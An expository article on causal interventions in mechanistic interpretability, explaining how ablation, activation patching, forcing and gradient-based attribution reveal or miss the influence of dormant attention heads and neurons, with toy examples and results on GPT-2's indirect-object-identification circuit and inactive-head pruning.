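# Causal interventions that reveal the hidden influence of dormant components in neural networks

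## Dormant components and the ways to test them

On any particular input, some of a neural network's many small parts appear to do nothing. A few of these turn out to matter, because the output changes when an experimenter switches them on or removes some other part. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, keep finding such parts and disagree about what they are.

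A component is any part of a network that one can intervene on: an attention head, a neuron, a whole layer, a direction in activation space, or a pathway through several of these. A dormant component has little or no measured effect on the output for the inputs under study, but can affect it under other inputs or under an intervention. Whether a component counts as dormant therefore depends on how its effect is measured and which inputs are studied, and most of the difficulties with the definition come from this dependence.

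### The parts of a transformer

Most of the research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. For each position in the text, it keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence. Each layer reads this vector and adds its result to it, so the final vector is the sum of the starting encoding and all the layers' outputs.

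Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to each of the tokens so far (it "attends" to tokens with large weights) and writes a transformed copy of what it finds there into the residual stream. One pair of learned matrices determines the weights, and another determines what the head writes. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers in the field often study, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

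A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, follows the heads in each layer and works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get the inputs of a large set of neurons, then passes each input through a function that moves negative values towards zero. It multiplies the resulting activations by a second matrix, the down-projection, and adds the result to the stream.

Heads and MLPs don't read the stream raw. A step called layer normalisation first subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by the length of what remains:

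$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

A learned linear map follows the division. The division complicates experiments because removing a large contribution from the stream changes the divisor, which rescales every other contribution.

After one more normalisation, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one raw score per vocabulary token. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities. Experimenters mostly prefer to use the logit difference, which is the logit for the right answer minus the logit for a chosen wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that, because the stream is a sum, each component adds some amount to the logit difference (normalisation aside), and that amount is a fair measure of its contribution. Changes in probability are a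 worse measure, because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as the effect of a component that merely favours names over other words.

### Why watching is not enough

A neuron's activation may be high whenever the text concerns Paris, even across thousands of sentences, without the network using that neuron to produce facts about Paris. Researchers usually look for such correlations with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from a network's activations. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. They would use probes only to generate hypotheses.

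An MLP's down-projection $W_{out}$ maps some directions of neuron activity to zero. If $v$ is such a direction, then $W_{out}(a + cv) = W_{out}\,a$ for every activation $a$ and every number $c$. Two prompts might differ sharply along $v$, and a probe would tell them apart without error, but the difference would not reach any later layer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call such a direction causally disconnected.

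A neuron's inactivity is also misleading. Observing an activation of zero on one input doesn't show what the output would have been if the activation had been five, and influence depends on what would have happened otherwise. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this idea from David Hume to the philosopher David Lewis, who held that an event E depends on C if E would have occurred with C and would not have occurred without it. In medicine or history, we usually can't observe what would have happened without C. In a neural network, researchers can run the same input again with a single value changed and everything else upstream held fixed. Mueller also notes that the network's computation graph completely describes how any input becomes an output. Interpretability researchers therefore use interventions to test a component's influence.

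An intervention measures the effect of one change on particular inputs, with the rest of the network in a particular state. A component that shows no effect in such a test can still matter under other conditions.

### Four kinds of dormancy

A part may look inert for quite different reasons:

- It is silent on this input and active on others. In Pythia 70M, a small open language model, Mueller found units that activate inside bracketed citation marks, and a sentence about a trip to the store gives them nothing to respond to.
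- Its effect is hidden because another component does the same work. If each of two heads pushes "Mary" hard enough to settle the answer, deleting either one leaves "Mary" on top.
- It is a direction that does not vary across inputs but could steer the output. A prompt about the Eiffel Tower and a prompt about the Colosseum have the same value along it, yet a push along it would turn "Rome" into "Paris".
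- It is a pathway that no natural input activates. A neuron might switch on only when its input exceeds 3, in a network where no real text takes that input above 2.

These are hard to tell apart from the outside, and can be impossible to distinguish from useless components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen with a backup, a component whose effect grows once another component with the same function is removed. In its example, a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component match on everything one could record about each in the intact model, so no score built from those measurements can separate the two. The measurements are the component's activation, the derivative of the output with respect to it, and the effect of removing it alone.

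The distinctions between kinds of dormant component also depend on which inputs are chosen. Makelov and colleagues call a direction dormant if the two prompts being compared have roughly the same value along it, though a third prompt might have a different value. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) interpret the condition more strictly, requiring that the value not vary across any inputs. Under that interpretation, any push along a dormant direction puts the network in a state that none of its inputs produce, so the direction resembles the unused pathway.

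### Ablation, patching and forcing on three units

A toy network makes the main interventions easy to compare. It has three units, which receive a single number $x$:

$$A = 2x, \qquad B = 1, \qquad C = \max(0,\; x-3)$$

$$\text{output} = A + B - 3C$$

We treat the output as a logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", and assume natural inputs range from −1 to 2. The clean input, $x = 2$, gives an output of 5, so the answer is "Mary". The corrupted input, which is chosen to have the opposite answer, is $x = -1$. It gives an output of −1, so the answer is "John". Unit C is zero in both runs.

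Ablation replaces a component's activation with a value meant to carry no information about the input. The simplest choice is zero, which for A in the clean run lowers the output from 5 to 1. Another common choice is the component's mean, which for A over these two inputs is 1 and lowers the output to 2. Zeroing can change the output even when a component carries no information about the input. Unit B has the same value on every input, yet zeroing it lowers the output to 4, whereas replacing it with its mean changes nothing. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy in practice and suspected that this was because later parts of a network may rely on a component's average value as a constant.

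Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the technique for non-experts, gives an example in which an activation saved from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" replaces the corresponding activation in a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation was enough to shift it in that context. In the toy network, copying A's corrupted value of −2 into the clean run changes the output from 5 to −1. Patching B or C doesn't change the output, since each has the same value in both runs.

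Forcing sets or pushes a component to a chosen value, even if no input produces that value. "Steering" a language model by adding a vector to its residual stream is a form of forcing. Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as fifteen. Forcing C to 2 in the clean run lowers the output from 5 to −1.

| Run | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input, $x = 2$ | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
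| Corrupted input, $x = -1$ | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Clean, A ablated to zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, A ablated to its mean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Clean, B ablated to zero | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Clean, A patched from the corrupted run | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Clean, C ablated to zero or patched | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Clean, C forced to 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Patching A and forcing C both give an output of −1, the same as the corrupted input, so the outputs alone don't show which unit caused the switch from "Mary" to "John". The formulas show that when the input changes from 2 to −1, the change travels only through A, while C stays at zero. Raising the input to $x = 5$ does bring C to 2, but it also brings A to 10, so the output is 5 and the answer is still "Mary". No input produces the state with A at 4 and C at 2.

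And yet C does have a weight of −3 on the output. The experimenter didn't put it there.

### The running example: indirect object identification

Researchers have debated much of this using one small task in GPT-2 small, called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model's mean logit difference between the right name and the repeated one was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time. It gave that name an average probability of only 49%, which illustrates why the logit difference is the more useful measure here.

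Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and identified 26 attention heads, in seven groups, that together account for most of the model's performance on the task. They describe the model as finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

The first steps happen at the second "John", where duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has already occurred and at what position. Two more groups of heads produce the same signal in two steps. Previous token heads mark the word after the first "John" as having "John" before it, and induction heads at the second "John" then attend to the marked word.

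The remaining steps happen at the final word, "to". S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and write a signal that makes later heads attend less to both occurrences of "John". Three name mover heads, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 by layer and head, then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues passed names through the matrices that determine what each head writes. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

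Negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, do the reverse and make the model less likely to predict the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging helps the model avoid high loss when it is wrong. The seventh group, the backup name movers, normally contributes little but takes over the copying when the name movers are removed, which is why the task is so often cited in arguments about dormancy.

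Patching works well on the heads in this circuit that are visibly active. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals about the repeated name, one for its position and one for its identity. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the position signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, and reversing only the identity signal lowered it to 1.77. Reversing both lowered it to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The results for the MLPs, which the study did not otherwise examine, were more puzzling. The model still performed well when any single MLP after the first was knocked out, but it could not do the task when all of them after the first were knocked out together.

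The S-inhibition result is easy to accept because those heads were active before the intervention. A silent component has no such activity to serve as evidence, and a real network has no short formulas that would settle the question. Makelov and colleagues argue that patching along a chosen direction can create the variable it seems to find, through a dormant pathway. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also treats such effects as ones the network does not itself produce, but notes a reply by Wu and colleagues that they can still be meaningful. The dispute also applies to ablation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the components that seem to become active after a removal were already opposing the removed signal in the intact model. It therefore remains disputed whether an intervention on a silent component that changes the output reveals an existing influence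 or creates one.

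## How ablation, patching and forcing are designed

Whether an intervention reveals an influence or creates one depends partly on its design. Someone testing name mover head 9.9 on the IOI task must choose a replacement value for the head's output, a second prompt for comparison, which of the two runs to alter, a metric, and which later parts of the network may respond to the change. Any of these choices can change the result, and several can make a working head look dormant.

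### The replacement value

Write $A(x)$ for a component's activation on input $x$. Five replacements are common:

| Method | Replacement for $A(x)$ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What happens with no contribution from this component at all? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | How much does the output depend on the component's departures from its average? |
| Resampling | $A(X')$ | What happens if the component carries some other input's content? |
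| Gaussian noise | $A(x)+\varepsilon,\ \ \varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$ | How well does the output survive a blurred signal? |
| Optimal | $a^*=\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\,L(M_A(X,a),M(X))$ | How well can the rest of the network do with the best constant? |

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the task's inputs, $M(X)$ is the network's normal output, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output with the component held at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart two outputs are.

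Zeroing a component removes even what it contributes on every input, as with unit B, whereas replacing its output with a mean or resampled value preserves that contribution. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation but calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats the main experiments with means. In the IOI task, the correct next word is always a name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, point out that zero ablation therefore also tests the mechanism that makes the model predict a name, while mean ablation tests only the choice between names.

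Experimenters usually add Gaussian noise to the embeddings (the starting vectors) of a prompt's key tokens, with a standard deviation about three times that of the embeddings. They then look for activations from the noise-free run that restore the model's original output. The noise obscures the tokens' content without fully removing it, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly weaker.

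In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that replacing a component's activation does damage. The replacement deletes the information the component carried about the input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, an activation taken from a sentence about Alice might lead later layers to process the current sentence as if it were about Alice. It might also be inconsistent with the other components' activations and put the network in a state that did not occur in training. Li and Janson want to measure only the effect of the deletion, so they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage.

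No replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower expected loss than this constant. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from the constants it might take, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. Any extra loss under zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

Two small units make the differences visible. Unit A from the toy network takes the values 4 and −2 equally often, and the output rises and falls with it. A new unit, D, is 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, but the output depends only on its size, $|D|$, and so is always 1. The mean squared change in the output is:

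| Unit | Zero | Mean | Resampling | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Nothing downstream uses D's sign, so changes in the sign don't affect the output. Zero and mean ablation still give D a nonzero score, because D's mean is 0 and both methods therefore set it to a value it never takes. Resampling correctly gives D a score of zero, but it doubles A's score.

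Li and Janson ablated the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time on the IOI task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss under resampling. The proof already guarantees that optimal ablation gives the lowest loss, but the size of these gaps suggests that most of what the older methods measured was spoofing. Optimal ablation also has drawbacks. Its constant depends on the dataset and the loss, gradient descent finds it only approximately, and the search doesn't keep it within the range that natural inputs produce.

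If a component is silent on the entire dataset, the choice of ablation method makes no difference. Unit C is always 0 on natural inputs, so zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all show no effect, even though the unit has a weight of −3 on the output.

Finding a dormant component's hidden influence requires forcing, which sets the component to a value from outside the dataset. A push along a direction $v$ replaces the activation $A(x)$ with $A(x)+\alpha v$. Because $\alpha$ is not determined by a dataset, the result is hard to interpret unless the component's natural range is reported with it. Ahmad and colleagues place ablations on the same scale, treating them as points on a dose axis.

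### The second prompt and the direction of the patch

In activation patching, the corrupted prompt determines which components the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that, for the prompt "The Colosseum is in", patching from a prompt about the Louvre locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version locates those that handle the language. Patching a component that has the same activation on both prompts has no effect, however much the answer depends on it.

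The choice of which tokens to corrupt can keep patching from detecting even the best-known heads in the IOI circuit. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) counted a head as detected if its patching effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. When they corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name, they detected at most one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first mention and the indirect object instead, almost every variant of the method detected all three. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a related problem. If an activation differs between prompt pairs but not within any pair, patching replaces it with the same value.

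Zhang and Nanda also compared swapping a name with adding noise to its embedding. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. A swap exchanged the names' roles but kept this pattern, while noise split the attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (a normalised score of 1.04), but only 0.49 of it after noise. Noise also made head 0.10, which helps with the task, look harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network in states unlike any from training. They call their evidence tentative but recommend swaps wherever a suitable pair of prompts exists.

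A patch can go in either direction. In noising, the experimenter inserts activations from the corrupted run into the clean run to see which ones break the behaviour. In denoising, the experimenter inserts activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to see which ones restore it. For the toy network's unit A, noising lowers the output from 5 to −1 and denoising raises it from −1 to 5. The effects are no longer symmetric when several components combine, because each direction then misses some of them.

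Researchers can also patch several layers at once, but the combined effect isn't the sum of the single-layer effects. Zhang and Nanda found that, for factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring MLPs together gave a peak effect 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects.

### What to measure at the output

Researchers usually express a denoising result as the share of the clean behaviour that the patch restores:

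$$\text{recovery} = \frac{g_{\text{patched}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The score $g$ may be a logit difference or a probability, and the choice matters most for components that work against the right answer. Probabilities can't go below zero. In Zhang and Nanda's name-swap experiment, the corrupted run gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Negative name mover 11.10 caused a drop of 0.022, which was below their detection threshold of about 0.027, so it went undetected. When all the names were replaced with unrelated ones, the starting probability was only 0.0005 and neither negative head was detectable. Logits have no lower bound, and the logit difference still revealed both heads.

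The logit difference can also register recovery when a patch only damages the network. Suppose it is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and a patch does so much damage that both names get equal logits. The logit difference rises to 0, which counts as 50% recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits. During a search, they prefer continuous measures to accuracy or rank, because a component may contribute substantially to the answer without changing either.

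Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full output distributions. If $P$ gives the normal probabilities and $Q$ the probabilities after the intervention, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

with the sum running over every token $t$. It penalises any departure from the normal output, helpful or harmful, and so also registers changes that have nothing to do with the task.

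### What to hold fixed downstream

After an ordinary patch, every later component receives the change and responds to it. Path patching restricts the change to one route. Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can subtract the sender's clean output from a chosen receiver's input and add the sender's corrupted output, without editing any other component's input. The receiver's new output then passes to later components.

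Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to distinguish direct influence from influence that passes through another component. Suppose $A=1$ and $B$ copies $A$. In one network the output is $2B$, and in another it is $A+B$. Replacing $A$ with 0 lowers the output from 2 to 0 in both networks. Replacing it only on the direct path to the output has no effect in the $2B$ network but lowers the output to 1 in the $A+B$ network. Intervening on complete paths from input to output allows still finer tests, but Miller and colleagues note that the number of these paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

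An experimenter can also freeze part of a later component's computation. An upstream patch may change both a head's attention weights and the content it copies. Freezing the attention weights at their values from the original run lets the patch act only through the content. Whether this is sensible depends on the mechanism. S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, so freezing the name movers' attention weights would block that effect and make the S-inhibition heads appear to have no influence.

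Freezing normalisation means reusing the divisor from the original run. Suppose the residual stream is the sum of two perpendicular vectors with lengths 3 and 4, each with entries that average zero. The total length is 5, so layer normalisation scales the vectors to lengths 0.6 and 0.8. If the experimenter removes the longer one, the divisor falls to 3 and the shorter one grows from 0.6 to 1, even though the output of the component that wrote it hasn't changed. With a frozen divisor, it stays at 0.6. An experimenter who sees a component's effect grow after an ablation needs to know whether the component's output changed or only the divisor did.

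### Estimating effects from gradients

Activation patching takes a separate run for each component, which becomes expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass, the computation that gives the output's derivative with respect to every activation. Let $M(a)$ be the output measure as a function of an activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the change that the patch would make. The true effect $\Delta$ and the estimate $\hat\Delta$ are

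$$\Delta = M(a+\delta)-M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta}=\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line from the current state to the patched state, so it fails when the output bends along the way. Unit C in the toy network bends sharply at its threshold. At $x=2$, its input $z=x-3$ is −1, which is below the threshold, so a tiny change in $z$ doesn't affect the output. The gradient is therefore 0, and so is the estimate for a push of any size. But pushing $z$ to 2 raises C to 2 and lowers the output by 6. The estimate is exact if the gradient is taken at C's output instead, after the threshold is applied. The gradient there is −3, so the estimate for raising C to 2 is −6.

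Gradient estimates of a patch's effect also fail when a unit is saturated. Take an attention head that chooses between two tokens, "Mary" and "John", with a lead of 10 in the score for "Mary". Its weight on "Mary" is $1/(1+e^{-10})$, or 0.99995, and small changes in the lead barely change it. A patch that cuts the lead by 12 lowers the weight to 0.12, a fall of about 0.88, but the gradient estimate of that fall is only 0.0005.

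Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in real models to curvature in the rest of the network. They write it as

$$\Delta-\hat{\Delta}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. Earlier fixes used the curvature of the patched component alone. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with the local figure. Their correction adds the term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$ to the estimate, which takes one more backward pass and never requires the full matrix. For large patches they split $\delta$ into several steps and correct each one.

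Applied to the inactive unit and the saturated head, the methods give:

| | Pushing C's input from −1 to 2: change in output | Cutting the lead from 10 to −2: change in weight |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change | −6 | −0.88 |
| Gradient estimate | 0 | −0.0005 |
| With the correction | 0 | −0.004 |
| With the correction, in five steps | −5.4 | −1.01 |

A single correction doesn't help with C because a flat line has neither slope nor curvature. C also violates the smoothness assumption behind Zhang and Wang's error bounds, though the activation functions in most language models satisfy it.

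Zhang and Wang tested models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Gradient estimate | Corrected | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
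| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The correction works well on most of the IOI tests, but on Pythia-410M a single step overshoots and doubles the error. On factual recall, where the experimenters replaced a token with a random one, it leaves nearly all the error in place.

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, $|\delta^{\top}H\delta|/(2|\hat\Delta|)$, to flag estimates that need a closer look. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small ranked seventh by true effect on IOI but twenty-seventh by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score was 1.32, above the recommended threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to twelfth. In Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. If the estimate is exactly zero, the procedure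 treats the score as infinite and flags the component. This is right for a unit like C, but only direct patching or a multi-step correction would reveal its effect.

### How far circuit scores move with the method

A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of that performance remains, which they call faithfulness. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with other reasonable settings and got scores above 100% and below 0%.

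The scores depended on how the ablation was done. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, as did ablating at every token position rather than only at the positions outside the circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the scores. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, and the test closest to that description gave a median score well above 100%.

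The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Averaging the per-prompt percentages (75% and 1,000%) gives 538%. In Miller and colleagues' data, the scores for some individual prompts were in the tens of thousands of percent.

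Which connections belong to a circuit depends on the kind of ablation used to define it, as Miller and colleagues found in small transformers compiled from known programs. In one of these models, a connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection is part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical value. Three automatic search methods that had seemed to fail on these models recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers defined it with the same kind of ablation that the searches used.

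Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation is better than the other methods. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation (which takes the activation from a matched prompt with different names), automatic searches found IOI circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% lower loss than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. They take this as evidence that spoofing had unfairly penalised the hand-built circuit. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but optimal ablation also fits its constants separately to each circuit, which makes the test lenient.

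Later studies have mostly confirmed that results are sensitive to the replacement value. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests circuits for completing Python documentation, using activations from a corrupted prompt as the replacement. Under mean ablation instead, the circuits for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while the one for Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. But a large effect can appear whichever value is used. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples to give sums one higher than the true answer. Zero ablation, mean ablation and a replacement tailored to each prompt all removed this behavior, reducing accuracy on the altered sums to 0% and raising accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%.

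Some researchers now build the comparison into their experiments. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps a set of heads fixed and measures its effect under removal and under two directions of patching. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts the score of a fully ablated model, $m(\varnothing)$, before comparing the circuit $C$ with the full model $M$:

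$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C)-m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M)-m(\varnothing)]}$$

If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated model 1, this gives 67%, compared with 75% under the older formula.

### Stating the population of tests

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that researchers write every such result as an average over a declared population of tests:

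$$\theta=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal{D},\ I\sim\Pi}\,[Y(X,I)]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1 for one intervention on one input. Two experimenters who choose different interventions estimate different quantities, so both may be right even if their results differ.

Asiaee's example is a small network that classifies handwritten digits, along with a reduced version that keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swaps some of those units' activations for their values on another image and checks whether the two networks still agree. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best reduced network agreed with the original 99% of the time. At a 50% chance, agreement fell to 69%, so the reduced network's measured fidelity depends on the chance of swapping each unit.

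The proposal also covers sampling error. Estimating $\theta$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 tests under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, and that number must be fixed in advance. An experimenter who keeps checking and stops when the result looks good loses the guarantee, so Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often one looks. Searching many components requires a further correction, because at a 5% error rate a scan of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would produce about seven false positives even if no head had any effect.

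Asiaee's recovery scores count anything above 1 as 1 and anything below 0 as 0, which would hide anomalies like those that Miller and colleagues found. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads on the IOI task scored between 0.959 and 0.972 by this measure. Asiaee acknowledges that a precise estimate doesn't show that the chosen measure captures the mechanism.

A report of an ablation, patching or forcing experiment should state at least:

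- the inputs, the corrupted prompts, and what differs between them
- the component, the token positions, and whether the change reaches everything downstream or follows one path
- the replacement value and the dataset behind it or, for forcing, the size of the push relative to the component's natural range
- the direction of the patch
- any attention pattern or normalisation that the experimenter froze
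- the output measure, with the order of averaging and any clipping
- whether the effects come from actual interventions or from gradients
- the uncertainty, the number of components searched, and the rule for stopping

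## The view that silent heads and neurons can be removed without loss

If zeroing a component doesn't change the output, the simplest explanation is that the network wasn't using it. Pruning methods, which shrink networks by deleting parts, often rely on this explanation. It is most convincing for attention heads, because researchers can describe in detail how a head comes to contribute almost nothing.

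### How an attention head falls silent

A head's attention weights come from the softmax function, applied to a score $s_{ij}$ for each token $j$ that token $i$ can attend to. Its output is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors $v_j$, the content it would copy from each:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$$

A head's attention weights always sum to one, so it must attend to something even when no available token would help with the prediction. In trained language models, the surplus attention mostly goes to the first token, which is often a marker placed at the start of every text, with no meaning of its own. Researchers call a token that receives this surplus attention an attention sink.

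Attending to a sink token silences a head only if that token's value vector is short. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* that sink tokens have much shorter value vectors than other tokens. Suppose a head puts 98% of its weight on a first token whose value vector has length 0.1, and 2% on tokens whose value vectors have length 5. The head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, because its output has a length of at most $0.98\times0.1+0.02\times5=0.198$, about 4% of the length it would have if the head attended only to one ordinary token.

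Guo and colleagues argue that two effects of training reinforce each other here. While the first token's value vector is small, attending to it does no harm, so training raises its attention score wherever content from other tokens would worsen the prediction. Once the token has most of the attention, anything in its value vector reaches nearly every position, so training shrinks the vector further. In a simplified one-layer model, they prove that the score grows like $\tfrac12\log t$ with training time $t$ if the value vector is small and constant. They also trained a small transformer with a replacement for softmax whose weights need not sum to one. It learned its task without forming a sink, which supports their explanation.

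The same pattern appeared in OLMo-7B, an open language model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. On a short test prompt, the share of attention going to sink tokens in layer 24 rose quickly and then stayed above 90%.

### How many heads can go

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, looked for silent heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. They scored each head in six ways:

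- the average weight on the first token
- the entropy of the attention weights, which is low when a few tokens get most of the attention
- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all the value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of its output over all tokens

Dividing each score by its average over the heads in the same layer gave six more. The researchers set thresholds from the scores' distribution on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, so as to select between 0% and 30% of heads. They then recomputed the scores on every question, zeroed the selected heads and recorded the answer. The table gives the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's, averaged over the 14 models:

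| Benchmark | Selected by first-token attention | Selected by the best of the other 11 scores |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.61% | 12.18% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 10.01% | 21.38% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 6.90% | 14.45% |

On MMLU, the average output length relative to the layer was the best score for eight of the models. First-token attention did especially badly on the four OLMo-2 models. It never found more than 2.14% of heads there, while the best of the other scores found between 8% and 21%. One reason is that these models also tend to have sinks beyond the first token.

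Attention weights can also make an influential head look inactive. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found that transformers that process images have two kinds of sink, which look alike on a map of the attention weights. Some have value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Others have value vectors of ordinary length, so the head copies much the same content to every position, and zeroing that content substantially changes the network's final representation of the image.

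The 12% figure is somewhat generous because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reported the best of 11 scores for each model and chose the MMLU thresholds using MMLU itself. Some of the heads they zeroed were also far from silent. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, selecting 15% of heads on MMLU required a threshold of 0.457, so a head could count as inactive even if its output norm was nearly half its layer's average. The model kept its accuracy with 19.54% of heads zeroed, which requires an even higher threshold. Some of those heads must have been writing a fair amount into the residual stream, so the model's stable accuracy can't be explained by the removed heads being silent.

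Even a drop of one percentage point in accuracy on MMLU, which has 14,042 test questions, means a net increase of about 140 wrong answers.

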